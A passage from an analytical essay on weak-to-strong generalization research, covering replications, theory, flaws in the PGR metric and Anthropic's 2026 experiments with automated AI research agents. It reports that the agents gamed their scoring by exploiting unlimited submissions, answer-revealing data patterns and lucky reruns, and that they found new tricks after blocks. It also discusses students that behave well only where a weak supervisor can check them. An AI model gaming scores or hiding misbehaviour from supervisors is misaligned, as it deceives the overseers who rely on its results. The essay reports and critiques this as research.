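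One audience member at the OpenAI Forum had a related concern, that the confidence loss encourages the student to put its own view ahead of its supervisor's. This helps when the student knows better, but if the student's confident answer were a lie, the loss would reinforce it.

Burns answered that honesty can itself be elicited. A model that is deceiving people should know it, so developers need to get it to report the deception. They could train it to classify statements as true or false, or to say whether some behavior follows its instructions. This connects elicitation with alignment, but it assumes that a deceptive model would respond to such training as GPT-4 did to training on ordinary questions. No experiment in the paper involved a model with a reason to lie.

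Another audience member thought that human feedback must stop helping at some point. Izmailov replied that people would not have to teach a superhuman model what harm or unsafe code is, because it would already have learned these concepts from its training data. He accepted that human labels might leave some cases ambiguous, such as what counts as a harmful action, but hoped that the most important concepts would be clear enough for the model to identify despite poor labels.

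Some critics thought the approach addressed the wrong problem. *AI alignment as a translation problem* called weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight "largely misconceptions" of the alignment problem. It treats alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI systems compare their models of the world and look for plans that both consider beneficial. On LessWrong, a commenter challenged the weak-to-strong paper's assumption that nobody needs to solve hard philosophical questions about human values before building a safe superhuman researcher. The commenter argued that such a researcher would probably have to answer those questions itself, and did not see how anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Another replied that this might not matter if people used the system only for uncontroversial work, such as extending life.

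Others saw the two approaches as complementary. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh Radhakrishnan argued that they attack the same problem from different sides. Scalable oversight makes the overseer stronger, while weak-to-strong methods try to get more out of a model when the overseer's labels are unreliable. Radhakrishnan described the second as a "hope" that a simple change to the training objective might be enough. The 2023 results could support little more than that, since such a change had worked well on the language tasks but failed on the preference data.

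The best defense of the experiment is that almost no earlier research had studied this part of the problem. According to Burns and colleagues, most previous work was theoretical, was limited to toy problems, or studied people supervising models that did not yet surpass them. Their design put a weak supervisor over a much stronger student and could already produce results. They said it removed one important difference from the real problem, while admitting that others remained. This is a good argument for the research, and the critics' objections do little to weaken it. It does not answer the worry about models with goals of their own, which would require experiments with students that had some reason to mislead their supervisors. OpenAI released code with the paper, so other researchers could change the set-up themselves.

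## Replications, theory and harder tests of weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers outside OpenAI soon repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with models anyone can download. Strong students again outperformed their supervisors, but the large gain from the confidence loss was much harder to reproduce.

### Replication on open models

EleutherAI used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The team used 25 datasets, made up of the 22 language datasets from the original paper, two new ones and a second version of a set of science questions. On four of these, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored almost perfectly, so there was no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all the other 21, though by very different margins.

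That is good evidence that the effect does not depend on OpenAI's models. However, the team's standard setup included the confidence loss, so its uniformly positive results are not strictly results for plain finetuning. The team also scored models by how often they rank a random positive example above a random negative one, rather than by accuracy, so its PGR values are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

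EleutherAI found that the confidence loss did better than plain finetuning on 16 of 21 datasets. Chance alone would produce at least 16 wins only about 1.3 percent of the time, but counting wins ignores their size. Two tests that take size into account gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that some of the five defeats were large compared with the typical win. The team concluded that there was only weak evidence of a benefit.

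This does not refute OpenAI's figure of nearly 80 percent, because OpenAI's charts also show little benefit from the confidence loss for models of about this size. The largest gain came with GPT-4 as the student, where the gap between supervisor and student was widest. Outside researchers cannot repeat that experiment because the models are not public.

None of the other changes helped consistently. The team had the student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They also tried a softer reward for confidence, and skipping examples on which the student was already confident. Finally, they trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activations and used them to answer the questions, to replace the weak labels, or to discard the tenth of the labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions. The classifiers sometimes did better than the student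 but often did much worse.

The team suggested that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. The remaining gap to the ceiling is consistent with this, since correct labels can also teach a model something new.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) built on OpenAI's released code to repeat the image experiment, in which AlexNet supervises a DINO model. The table compares their results with OpenAI's. Two of their figures were calculated from the others.

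| Student | Team | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO | Burns and colleagues | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58 |
| Smaller DINO | Jeon and colleagues | 56.3 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 74 |
| Larger DINO | Burns and colleagues | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42 |
| Larger DINO | Jeon and colleagues | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 61 |

The effect was somewhat stronger in the replication. The confidence loss also helped here, raising the larger student's accuracy from 66.8 to 68.3 percent. But it did not help when Jeon and colleagues trained language models to judge Amazon reviews. A Llama student scored 70.0 percent with the confidence loss and 70.2 without it, and a Qwen student scored 68.2 with and 68.6 without.

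### The misfit theorem

A student can improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a precise version of this for tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the correct answer:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the weak labels. According to the theorem, the student improves on its supervisor by at least this amount.

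Suppose two essays both deserve a score of 3, and the supervisor gives one a 5 and the other a 2. The strong model represents the essays as equally good, so any scoring rule it can learn gives them the same score. The score closest to the weak labels is 3.5. The supervisor's error is (2² + 1²) / 2 = 2.5, and the misfit is (1.5² + 1.5²) / 2 = 2.25. The student's error is 0.5² = 0.25, which equals 2.5 minus 2.25.

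The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the set of rules the student can learn must be convex, meaning that a blend of any two rules in the set is also in the set. This holds if developers retrain only a model's last, linear layer. Second, one of those rules must give all the correct answers. The student then picks the rule nearest to the weak labels, and the inequality follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

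Changing the scores in the example shows how much depends on the supervisor's mistakes and on the second assumption:

| Correct scores | Weak labels | Student's scores | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 5 and 2 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

In the second row, the supervisor overrates both essays. The student can learn that mistake, so it does, and gains nothing. In the third row, the essays differ in quality, but the student cannot tell them apart. This breaks the second assumption, and the misfit now measures how much the student has lost.

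An overseer without an answer key would see only the weak labels and the student's scores, which are identical in the first and third rows. The overseer could easily calculate the misfit, but could not tell from it alone whether the student had improved.

Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations when they swapped the two models. It also happened without a swap when they gave both models very little data in the first stage of training. The larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one and, as the student, did worse than its supervisor. The researchers concluded that "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's representation and not only to its size.

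In a second version of the theorem, no available rule has to be perfect, and the student sees only a limited number of examples. Each relaxation adds an error term to the inequality. In tests on simulated data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews, the gain was close to the misfit. The pattern also held in simulations that broke the convexity assumption.

The team proposed using the theorem to choose among students trained by different supervisors, picking the student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. This found the best student on two of three molecular datasets. On the third, it picked a student with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84. For some supervisors the difference was negative, which a squared error cannot be, so the extra error terms were too large to ignore. The method also requires knowing the supervisor's true error, and therefore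 having some correct answers.

The theorem does not cover classification, which includes the yes-or-no questions behind OpenAI's best-known figure. Charikar and colleagues expect the general principle to carry over, since disagreement and improvement also went together in OpenAI's experiments. But in classification, the student can disagree with its supervisor by giving a wrong answer where the supervisor gave the right one.

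### Which mistakes a student corrects

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) dealt with classification. In its main example, the supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly, including its mistakes. The result is different if the student has learned from pretraining to treat sentences with similar meanings alike. For example, the rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" positive and correctly labels "a horrible waste of time" negative. If this student copied the mistake on the first phrase, it would also mislabel the second. In this theory, students correct the mistakes they cannot copy without making others.

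The theory requires mislabeled examples to have enough correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases. A number c, called the expansion, measures how well connected the two groups are. If c is 0.8, any large enough group containing half of the correctly labeled reviews must have neighbors among at least 40 percent of the mislabeled ones. For a student that always gives neighbors the same answer, and under some further conditions, the result is:

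student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the share of weak labels that are wrong. When c is above two thirds, the last term is negative and the guarantee becomes much stronger.

Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews, using a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model. The table covers reviews that the rule had labeled and shows the worst of five training runs.

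| Reviews | Wrong weak labels (%) | Expansion c | Guaranteed maximum error (%) | Student's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11 | 0.85 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive | 33 | 0.50 | 37 | 35 |

For positive reviews, the student disagreed with 29 percent of the weak labels, so the formula gives 0.29 + 0.33 × 0.25, or about 37 percent. The paper uses a tighter version of the formula for negative reviews. The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. On reviews with no label, its error rates were 16 and 29 percent, much better than guessing.

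This is a small test with one rule and one kind of student, but the theory correctly predicted where the student would improve. An overseer could not use the theory this way, because measuring the expansion requires knowing which labels are wrong. The theory also fits OpenAI's finding that the gain almost disappeared when the question included the supervisor's answer, since the student could then simply copy every mistake.

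### When the supervisor's bias remains

Other theorists make assumptions under which the student inherits some of its supervisor's bias. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) treat a model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as personas it can adopt, and alignment as a change in how often the model uses each one. The weak labels indicate which concept people want but also contain errors.

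In this framework, a strong model trained directly on weak labels never reaches the right answer, however much data there is, because it learns their errors too. Label refinement is meant to avoid this. The strong model reads some of the weakly labeled examples, infers the intended task and writes new labels, which become the training data.

Refinement helps but leaves a bias of its own. If the examples make the model 90 percent sure which persona is wanted, about a tenth of its new labels will still come from other personas. A student trained on those labels will learn the same mixture, and more labels of this kind will not correct it. The method therefore never fully reaches its target, although the student may still be much better than its supervisor.

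Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized method that does reach the target in theory. They tested a version of it in a small experiment that used answers from four weaker models to teach GPT-4o mini a persona. Training directly on those answers made the model less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The version of the idealized method sorted GPT-4o mini's own outputs into clusters, found the cluster closest to the weaker models' answers and trained the model on that cluster alone. This transferred the persona without lowering accuracy.

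The experiment assumed that the strong model's outputs were a mixture of a wanted and an unwanted persona, which is the situation the third method was designed for. The researchers say the method may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their results do not contradict the more hopeful theorems, because the two rest on different assumptions about the supervisor's mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out which assumptions fit a particular task.

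### What pretraining contributes

The more hopeful theories assume that the student already represents the task well. In 2026, Yao and colleagues tested partly trained models and found that weak-to-strong generalization emerges during pretraining. They also offered a mathematical explanation of why.

In their simplified setting, a task corresponds to one direction in a space with d dimensions. A randomly initialized model starts out almost perpendicular to that direction, with an alignment on the order of 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. If the task has no simple trend to follow and the amount of data grows only in proportion to d, training barely moves the model from where it started, even with correct labels. Such a model would do worse than any supervisor with some real grasp of the task.

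Pretraining can place the model near the right direction. If r is its remaining distance from the truth, the expected pull towards the truth is at least:

μr² − φr

μ measures how strongly the task itself pulls the model in, and φ is an upper limit on the bias in the weak labels. The net pull is guaranteed to be positive as long as the distance r is greater than φ/μ. For example, with μ = 2 and φ = 0.2, the student is guaranteed to get closer until the distance is 0.1. After that, the supervisor's bias may cancel any further progress. This matches a common experimental result, in which students improve at first and then level off.

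In their three worked examples, the region where this is guaranteed extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the right direction, though their simulations worked from as far as about 50 degrees. The theory is therefore better at explaining a possible mechanism than at predicting what a particular language model will do.

When Yao and colleagues tested real language models, weak-to-strong generalization was stronger in those that represented concepts as straight directions in their internal activations. This correlation fits the theory, but many things about a model improve together during pretraining, so the correlation does not show which of them matters.

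The theory also requires the patterns learned in pretraining to overlap with the task. A model trained on a lot of human text probably meets this condition for judging film reviews, but nobody knows whether it would for work that no person has been able to do or explain.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the supervisor learned from the same kind of data that it later labeled. But people supervising a very capable system might have to judge work unlike anything they had seen. Jeon and colleagues imitated this by training AlexNet on ordinary photographs and then having it label images corrupted in one of 19 ways, such as with blur, fog or random noise. They trained the student on those labels and tested it on other images with the same corruption.

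The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19. That count comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. With AlexNet in its standard form, the student did worse on 6 kinds of corruption. When the team retrained AlexNet's last layer, it did worse on 14. The size of the problem therefore depended heavily on a detail of the set-up. These are some results from the second version:

| Corruption | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) |
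|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated colors | 44.3 | 47.7 | 60.1 |
| JPEG compression | 35.7 | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Zoom blur | 16.0 | 14.7 | 40.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 4.7 | 3.9 | 40.1 |

The student never lost more than two points. Its small gains are more worrying, because correct labels would have raised its accuracy much further. The result for Gaussian noise is unsurprising, since more than 95 percent of the labels were wrong. The result for JPEG compression is more informative, because the supervisor was right about a third of the time and the student still learned nothing useful from it.

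The team's other tests were less discouraging. On three sets of images with more natural changes, the student gained 3.0 points on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations and 0.9 on tissue samples from different hospitals, but lost 0.5 on satellite images from different periods. The team also tested language models on judging reviews by new reviewers, and on answering American medical exam questions with a supervisor that had trained on Indian ones. The students beat their supervisors in all five pairings, by 0.3 to 4.6 points.

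The paper's abstract therefore overstates a discouraging result when it says that plain weak-to-strong generalization "fails under distribution shifts". The method often failed on corrupted images but usually produced a small gain elsewhere.

Jeon and colleagues proposed a remedy called RAVEN, which uses several supervisors. The student starts with examples on which they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor while it trains on the rest. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no correct answers to check against. On the three natural image sets, average accuracy was 46.8 percent with one supervisor, 49.7 percent with a simple average of three, and 51.5 percent with RAVEN, against a ceiling of 81.2 percent.

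In the main tests, the supervisors differed only in the random numbers used to train them, though the method also worked with supervisors of different designs. Human supervisors with similar training might share a mistake, and starting with the examples they all agree on would then teach the student that mistake first.

### Overfitting to weak labels

Students can also overfit to their supervisor on familiar tasks. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, studied this on mathematics problems where the models wrote out full solutions. They used the 8-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3 to supervise the 70-billion-parameter base version. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, plain training on the supervisor's solutions brought the student to 75.2 percent, only about 0.4 points above the supervisor.

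To remove doubtful labels, the team had the supervisor solve each problem ten times and kept only the problems on which enough of its answers agreed. The student's accuracy rose to 80.3 percent. But beyond a certain point, stricter filtering made the student worse, even though a larger share of the remaining labels were correct.

The filter had removed the hard problems. The average difficulty of the training problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5 as the filter became stricter, and the share of problems about counting and probability fell from 10.8 to 4.3 percent. The team then had the partly trained student solve the discarded problems and added back those on which its answers agreed. This brought accuracy on GSM8K to 81.5 percent. Adding all the student's answers without a filter never helped and usually did harm.

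These results are encouraging because neither filter needs an answer key. But the best level of strictness for the filter varied a great deal between tasks, and the highest scores come from testing several levels against an answer key. Filtering by agreement also keeps any mistake that the supervisor makes consistently.

Shi and colleagues describe overfitting to a supervisor's mistakes as a form of AI deception. That label is misleading, because a student that has simply learned its supervisor's mistakes isn't deceiving anyone. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied a problem closer to deception, in which the student also has a second objective that conflicts with its supervisor's. They argue that a strong model may then behave well where the weak supervisor can tell good behavior from bad, and badly where it can't. This addresses a gap in the original experiments,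 where the student had no incentive to mislead its supervisor. But an objective that researchers add in training may differ from one that a model develops without anyone noticing.

### How PGR can mislead

PGR does not show how large the gap between supervisor and ceiling is, and it is unstable when that gap is small. Suppose the supervisor scores 70 percent, the student 71.6 and the ceiling 72, for a PGR of 0.8. With a ceiling of 72.5 percent, the PGR would be 0.64, and with a ceiling of 71.5 percent, it would be 1.07. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score of about 70 percent by 1.4 points in either direction, so an experiment of that size could not usefully measure this PGR.

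In one of the tests on Amazon reviews by Jeon and colleagues, the supervisor scored 69.74 percent and the ceiling was 71.33 percent, a gap of only 1.59 points. An alternative method scored 66.29 percent, about three and a half points below the supervisor, so its PGR was −218 percent. RAVEN's PGR was 75 percent on another set of reviews, where it gained 3.0 points, but only 21 percent on tissue samples, where it gained 6.8 points.

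Relative changes in PGR exaggerate gains further. The same paper's abstract claims that RAVEN outperforms alternatives "by over 30%" on unfamiliar data, referring to the proportional increase in PGR. On images, the average PGR rose from 10.4 percent with a simple average of supervisors to 16.1 percent with RAVEN, an increase of 55 percent, while accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The 45 percent in Google DeepMind's debate experiment likewise corresponded to about two points.

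Summaries across datasets can hide failures. Suppose the PGR on five tasks is 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5. The median is 0.8, although the method barely worked on one task and did harm on another. OpenAI's figure of nearly 80 percent was a median over 22 datasets. An average would reflect the failures more, but a single task with a tiny gap between weak and strong performance can dominate it. A single score can also hide failures within one dataset, as it would have in the film-review experiment if Lang and colleagues had not reported positive and negative reviews separately.

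A PGR above 100 percent means that the student beat a model trained on correct labels, so the supposed ceiling understated what the model could do. Shi and colleagues report several such values. On GSM8K, the student scored 81.5 percent, with a PGR of 120.5 percent, and their figures imply a ceiling of about 80.4 percent. In another experiment, with DeepSeek models on the harder MATH problems, the student scored 22.4 percent against a ceiling of about 19.6 percent, for a PGR of 134 percent. That difference is 14 problems on a 500-problem test and could be partly luck.

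The supervisor's solutions may also have been better training material than the reference solutions used for the ceiling. A correct answer can have an explanation too terse to teach a model much. In these experiments, the supervisor had already been trained as an assistant and the student was a base model, so the student may have learned a useful way of laying out its reasoning. That would be a benefit, but it would not show that weak supervision is better than correct supervision.

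Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the supervisor, student and ceiling scores for every task, along with how much they vary between runs. They should also report the strong model's score before any finetuning, since PGR does not include it. These details matter even more when researchers optimize for PGR, as Anthropic did in 2026, because a method can then raise PGR by exploiting flaws in the measure.

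## The 2026 experiment in which AI agents raised the recovered gap to 0.97

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, the job of raising PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that the agents reached 0.97 on chat preferences, the kind of task on which OpenAI had recovered least in 2023. Two of the researchers had spent a week on the same task and reached 0.23. Jan Leike, a co-author, had helped lead OpenAI's weak-to-strong team.

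People have cited the 0.97 result as evidence that weak supervision can recover nearly the whole gap and that AI agents can do alignment research better than people. The experiment supports a narrower version of each claim.

### The task and the comparison with people

The weak supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen base model with 4 billion. The team chose this pair because the performance gap was substantial, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. This performance gap was almost certainly much narrower than the widest in OpenAI's experiments.

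The models had to pick the better of two chat replies. Some test questions came from the same datasets as the training data and others from different ones. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on the weak labels, training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about, drawing out the student's own answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that would help the supervisor.

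The agents started with the code for those methods. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but could share findings and code with the others. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The human researchers were also tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The experiment therefore shows that agents can try many ideas cheaply, at about $22 an hour each, but not what two researchers could do with 800 hours and the same freedom.

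People also helped the agents by giving each one a short, vague direction to explore. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human figure, or a little under 0.7. However, agents did worse when the team prescribed a fixed sequence of steps than when it let them decide what to test first.

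### What the agents invented

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence that might be wrong. The strong model first compares the two replies several times, using different wordings and putting the replies in both orders. The method then estimates how reliable each weak label is and uses Bayes' rule to combine the label with the strong model's own comparisons.

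Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A, and labels like this one are right 70 percent of the time whichever reply is better. If the strong model gives A only a 20 percent chance of being better, the combined probability is:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

The student therefore learns to favor B, against its supervisor's label. But if the strong model gives A a 50 percent chance, the result is 0.7, and the weak label is unchanged. The method can correct labels only if the strong model already clearly favors one answer. The method then trains the student on these probabilities and recalculates them using the student's predictions, repeating both steps once.

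A much simpler method scored 0.68. The student trained first on the half of the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, and then on all of them with a lower learning rate. This is close to one of the methods that the researchers had tuned by hand without getting above 0.23. The extra stage may explain such a large jump between two similar methods, but so could a poorly tuned human baseline or repeated testing that raised the agents' scores.

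The researchers had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. They found most of the ideas simple and intuitive, and understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect later ideas to be harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results, since the agents might then produce methods that score well but that nobody can follow.

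### Unlimited scoring and shortcuts

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose among methods. A score used to choose a method is no longer an independent measure of how good that method is.

For example, suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.6, and chance typically moves each measured score by 0.1. The best of the 100 will then score about 0.85 on average. Chance variation of that size would not produce a score of 0.97 from methods with a true PGR of 0.23, so the agents very probably made real progress. But the final figure is probably too high by an unknown amount.

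The team considered limiting submissions, but found that only a very strict limit, about ten over hundreds of hours of work, prevented abuse. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still exploited the scoring. Scoring the chosen method once on questions the agents could never test against would have given a fairer figure.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the mathematics and coding data, they found patterns that revealed many of the right answers, and some checked answers without using the supervisor or the student. Others used the scoring system to learn answers, or ran training many times and kept the run that scored best by chance. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

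Some shortcuts that relied on patterns in the mathematics and coding data passed the usual check for overfitting, because they also did well on the less familiar test questions for those tasks. The team used chat preferences for the main experiment because that data was harder to game. It recommends testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on chat preferences and applied them to judging mathematical solutions and computer code. They could adjust the methods' settings for the new tasks but could not add or remove components. They also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its products.

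| Method | Where the team tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | Chat preferences | PGR 0.97 |
| Best method | Mathematics | PGR 0.94 |
| Best method | Code | PGR 0.47 |
| Second method | Mathematics | PGR 0.75 |
| Second method | Code | Made matters worse |
| Bayesian method (0.78 on chat) | Claude Sonnet 4, chat preferences | Gain of 0.5 points, within noise |

The mathematics result is good evidence that the best method works on more than one dataset. On code, the method recovered only half as much of the gap, which was still twice what the researchers' own methods had achieved. The second method failed on code because it relied heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much worse on code than on mathematics.

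The trial on Sonnet 4 failed for a similar reason. The model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, as in the example above where the strong model gave each reply an even chance. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences badly, since they had only asked the model to answer A or B immediately, without letting it reason first or trying finer ways of scoring the replies. They also point out that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

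The team tried one idea once, without success, and it was not the idea that scored 0.97. The result does not support using these methods on production models, but it also does not show that the best method would fail there. The team reported the gain in points rather than as a PGR, so it is hard to compare with the other results.

### Two accounts from Anthropic

Anthropic's two posts differ on which method the team tried on Sonnet 4. The technical post names the Bayesian method, while the general post describes the trial as a test of the agents' "most effective method". The technical post is more likely to be right, because it explains how the method works and why it failed. The general post's apparent mistake made the result look worse for Anthropic than it was, because it implied that the 0.97 method had failed in production.

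In other ways, the general post is more careful. The technical post opens by claiming that the agents "outperform human researchers" and that automating this kind of research is already practical. Anthropic told general readers that the result was "certainly not a sign" that AI models had become general-purpose alignment scientists. It explained that the team had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success. But the general post left out the unlimited scoring and the agents' use of the scoring system to learn answers, so its readers had less reason to doubt the 0.97.

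On X, Leike announced "fully autonomous progress on scalable oversight research", as measured by PGR. He was right to name the measure, but "fully autonomous" is too strong, because people had chosen the problem, built the datasets and given the agents different starting points. The agents did much worse without those different starting points.

Anthropic described the result again in June in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that help develop their successors. The essay calls the work an "open-ended research project", although in April the company had stressed how neatly defined the problem was. It mentions that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models and that people chose the problem and the scoring, but it omits the unlimited scoring and the shortcuts. It also says that people's only meaningful role was setting the direction, which undervalues the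 work of designing a fair test and catching the agents when they gamed it.

### Headlines in both directions

*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) divides the agents' PGR of 0.97 by the two people's 0.23, which gives about 4.2. This ratio does not measure how good the agents are at research, because it also depends on how well the people did. If the people had reached only 0.05, the same agents would have looked 19 times better. The ratio also ignores the difference in hours between the agents and the people.

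The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* erred the other way. Its headline went on to say that the results "vanished in production", and the article said that Anthropic had tried the winning method on Sonnet 4. The journalists were repeating Anthropic's own mistake. The article was otherwise more informative about the shortcuts than Anthropic's general post, and it reported the results on mathematics and code.

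In his newsletter *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) described "very early and tentative signs" that AI research could be automated. He labeled the Sonnet 4 trial "Doesn't generalize", shortly after reporting that the best method had worked on two new tasks. He then suggested that if machines learned to choose their own research directions, the result might be "an entire machine civilization". The experiment provides little evidence about that, since it tested agents on a problem that people had already reduced to a numerical score.

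Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate in 2018, focused on this limit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites the Anthropic study as an example of early automation, in which agents optimize a measure while people decide what the results mean. The researchers expect more trouble later, when agents invent measures such as PGR themselves and judge whether the evidence shows that a new system is safe. People often judge such questions badly, so agents trained on human approval could learn to produce mistakes that reviewers miss. Many copies of one model might also make the same mistake, in which case a large number of agreeing studies would be weaker evidence than they seemed.

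Anthropic accepts that most alignment problems are less neat than this one, but hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents for work that is harder to measure. Bowkis and colleagues also consider weak-to-strong generalization a leading option, but point out that researchers would have to predict whether it had worked, because they could not test it directly. Anthropic's transfer tests show that such predictions could be hard. The second method worked on one new task but hurt performance on another, and the team could tell which was which only because both tasks had answer keys.

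### The August follow-up

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied a similar approach to ten other problems, such as deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They corrected several weaknesses in how the April study had tested the agents' ideas, but did not test weak-to-strong generalization or the method that had scored 0.97.

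Groups of five agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, devised ways to train small open models. For each problem, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The team calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score each method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. If a method closed 90 percent of the distance on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, its ordinary average would be 63 percent and its geometric mean 43 percent. A method that did nothing for one benchmark scored zero overall.

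For every problem, the team kept another benchmark completely hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The team then used those benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, a tool in which an AI system tries to provoke bad behavior from a model in simulated conversations. The methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison and kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the team let agents optimize only one benchmark, the result did not generalize, which supports the April recommendation to use several.

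These tests are much better than the ones the agents faced in April, and they make it likely that the improvements on these small models were real. On the benchmarks that the agents could see, the share of the distance closed by the best methods ranged from 26 percent for flattery to 96 percent for reward hacking. A monitoring system also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

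The comparison with people was again uneven. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, but could not test and revise it. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues say biases it upwards. Anthropic said when announcing the study that on deception the agents had closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers 20 percent. The first figure averages the agents' best methods over several runs, while the second averages all six human proposals. Anthropic reported in the same announcement that the agents beat the best human proposal by only 20 percent.

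Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) worded their claims more cautiously in another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. In the abstract, they now say that the methods "largely" preserved the models' other abilities and that the human proposals were one-shot.

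The follow-up also returned to production models, using Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts closed 65 percent of the distance to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Anthropic called this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but the experiment covered only ten kinds of failure, and the usual procedure has to address many more. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the Petri score, so this result lacks the independent check the team used with the smaller models.

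## Why the results were read generously, and whether that was a mistake

The generous readings of debate and weak-to-strong generalization have several possible explanations, which predict different errors. If researchers believed what they hoped was true, both their headline claims and their careful estimates would be too high. If they mainly stressed their best results, abstracts and opening paragraphs would overstate the findings, but the correct figures would appear further down. If the cause was money or reputation, the errors would tend to favor their employers. If the readings were reasonable, people would have claimed little more than that the work was worth continuing.

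### Does hoping for a result make people expect it?

Psychologists call it desirability bias when wanting an outcome makes a person think it more likely. People often expect the outcome they want. In 1932, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win the American presidential election, while 73 percent of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that such figures don't show that hope caused the expectation. The same information about a candidate might have produced both, or some voters might have come to prefer the candidate who looked likely to win.

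They therefore reviewed experiments that controlled which outcome people wanted. In a typical one, people know what share of a pack of cards is marked, and a marked card wins them points or money on some draws and loses it on others. The effect of hope depended on what the experimenters asked for:

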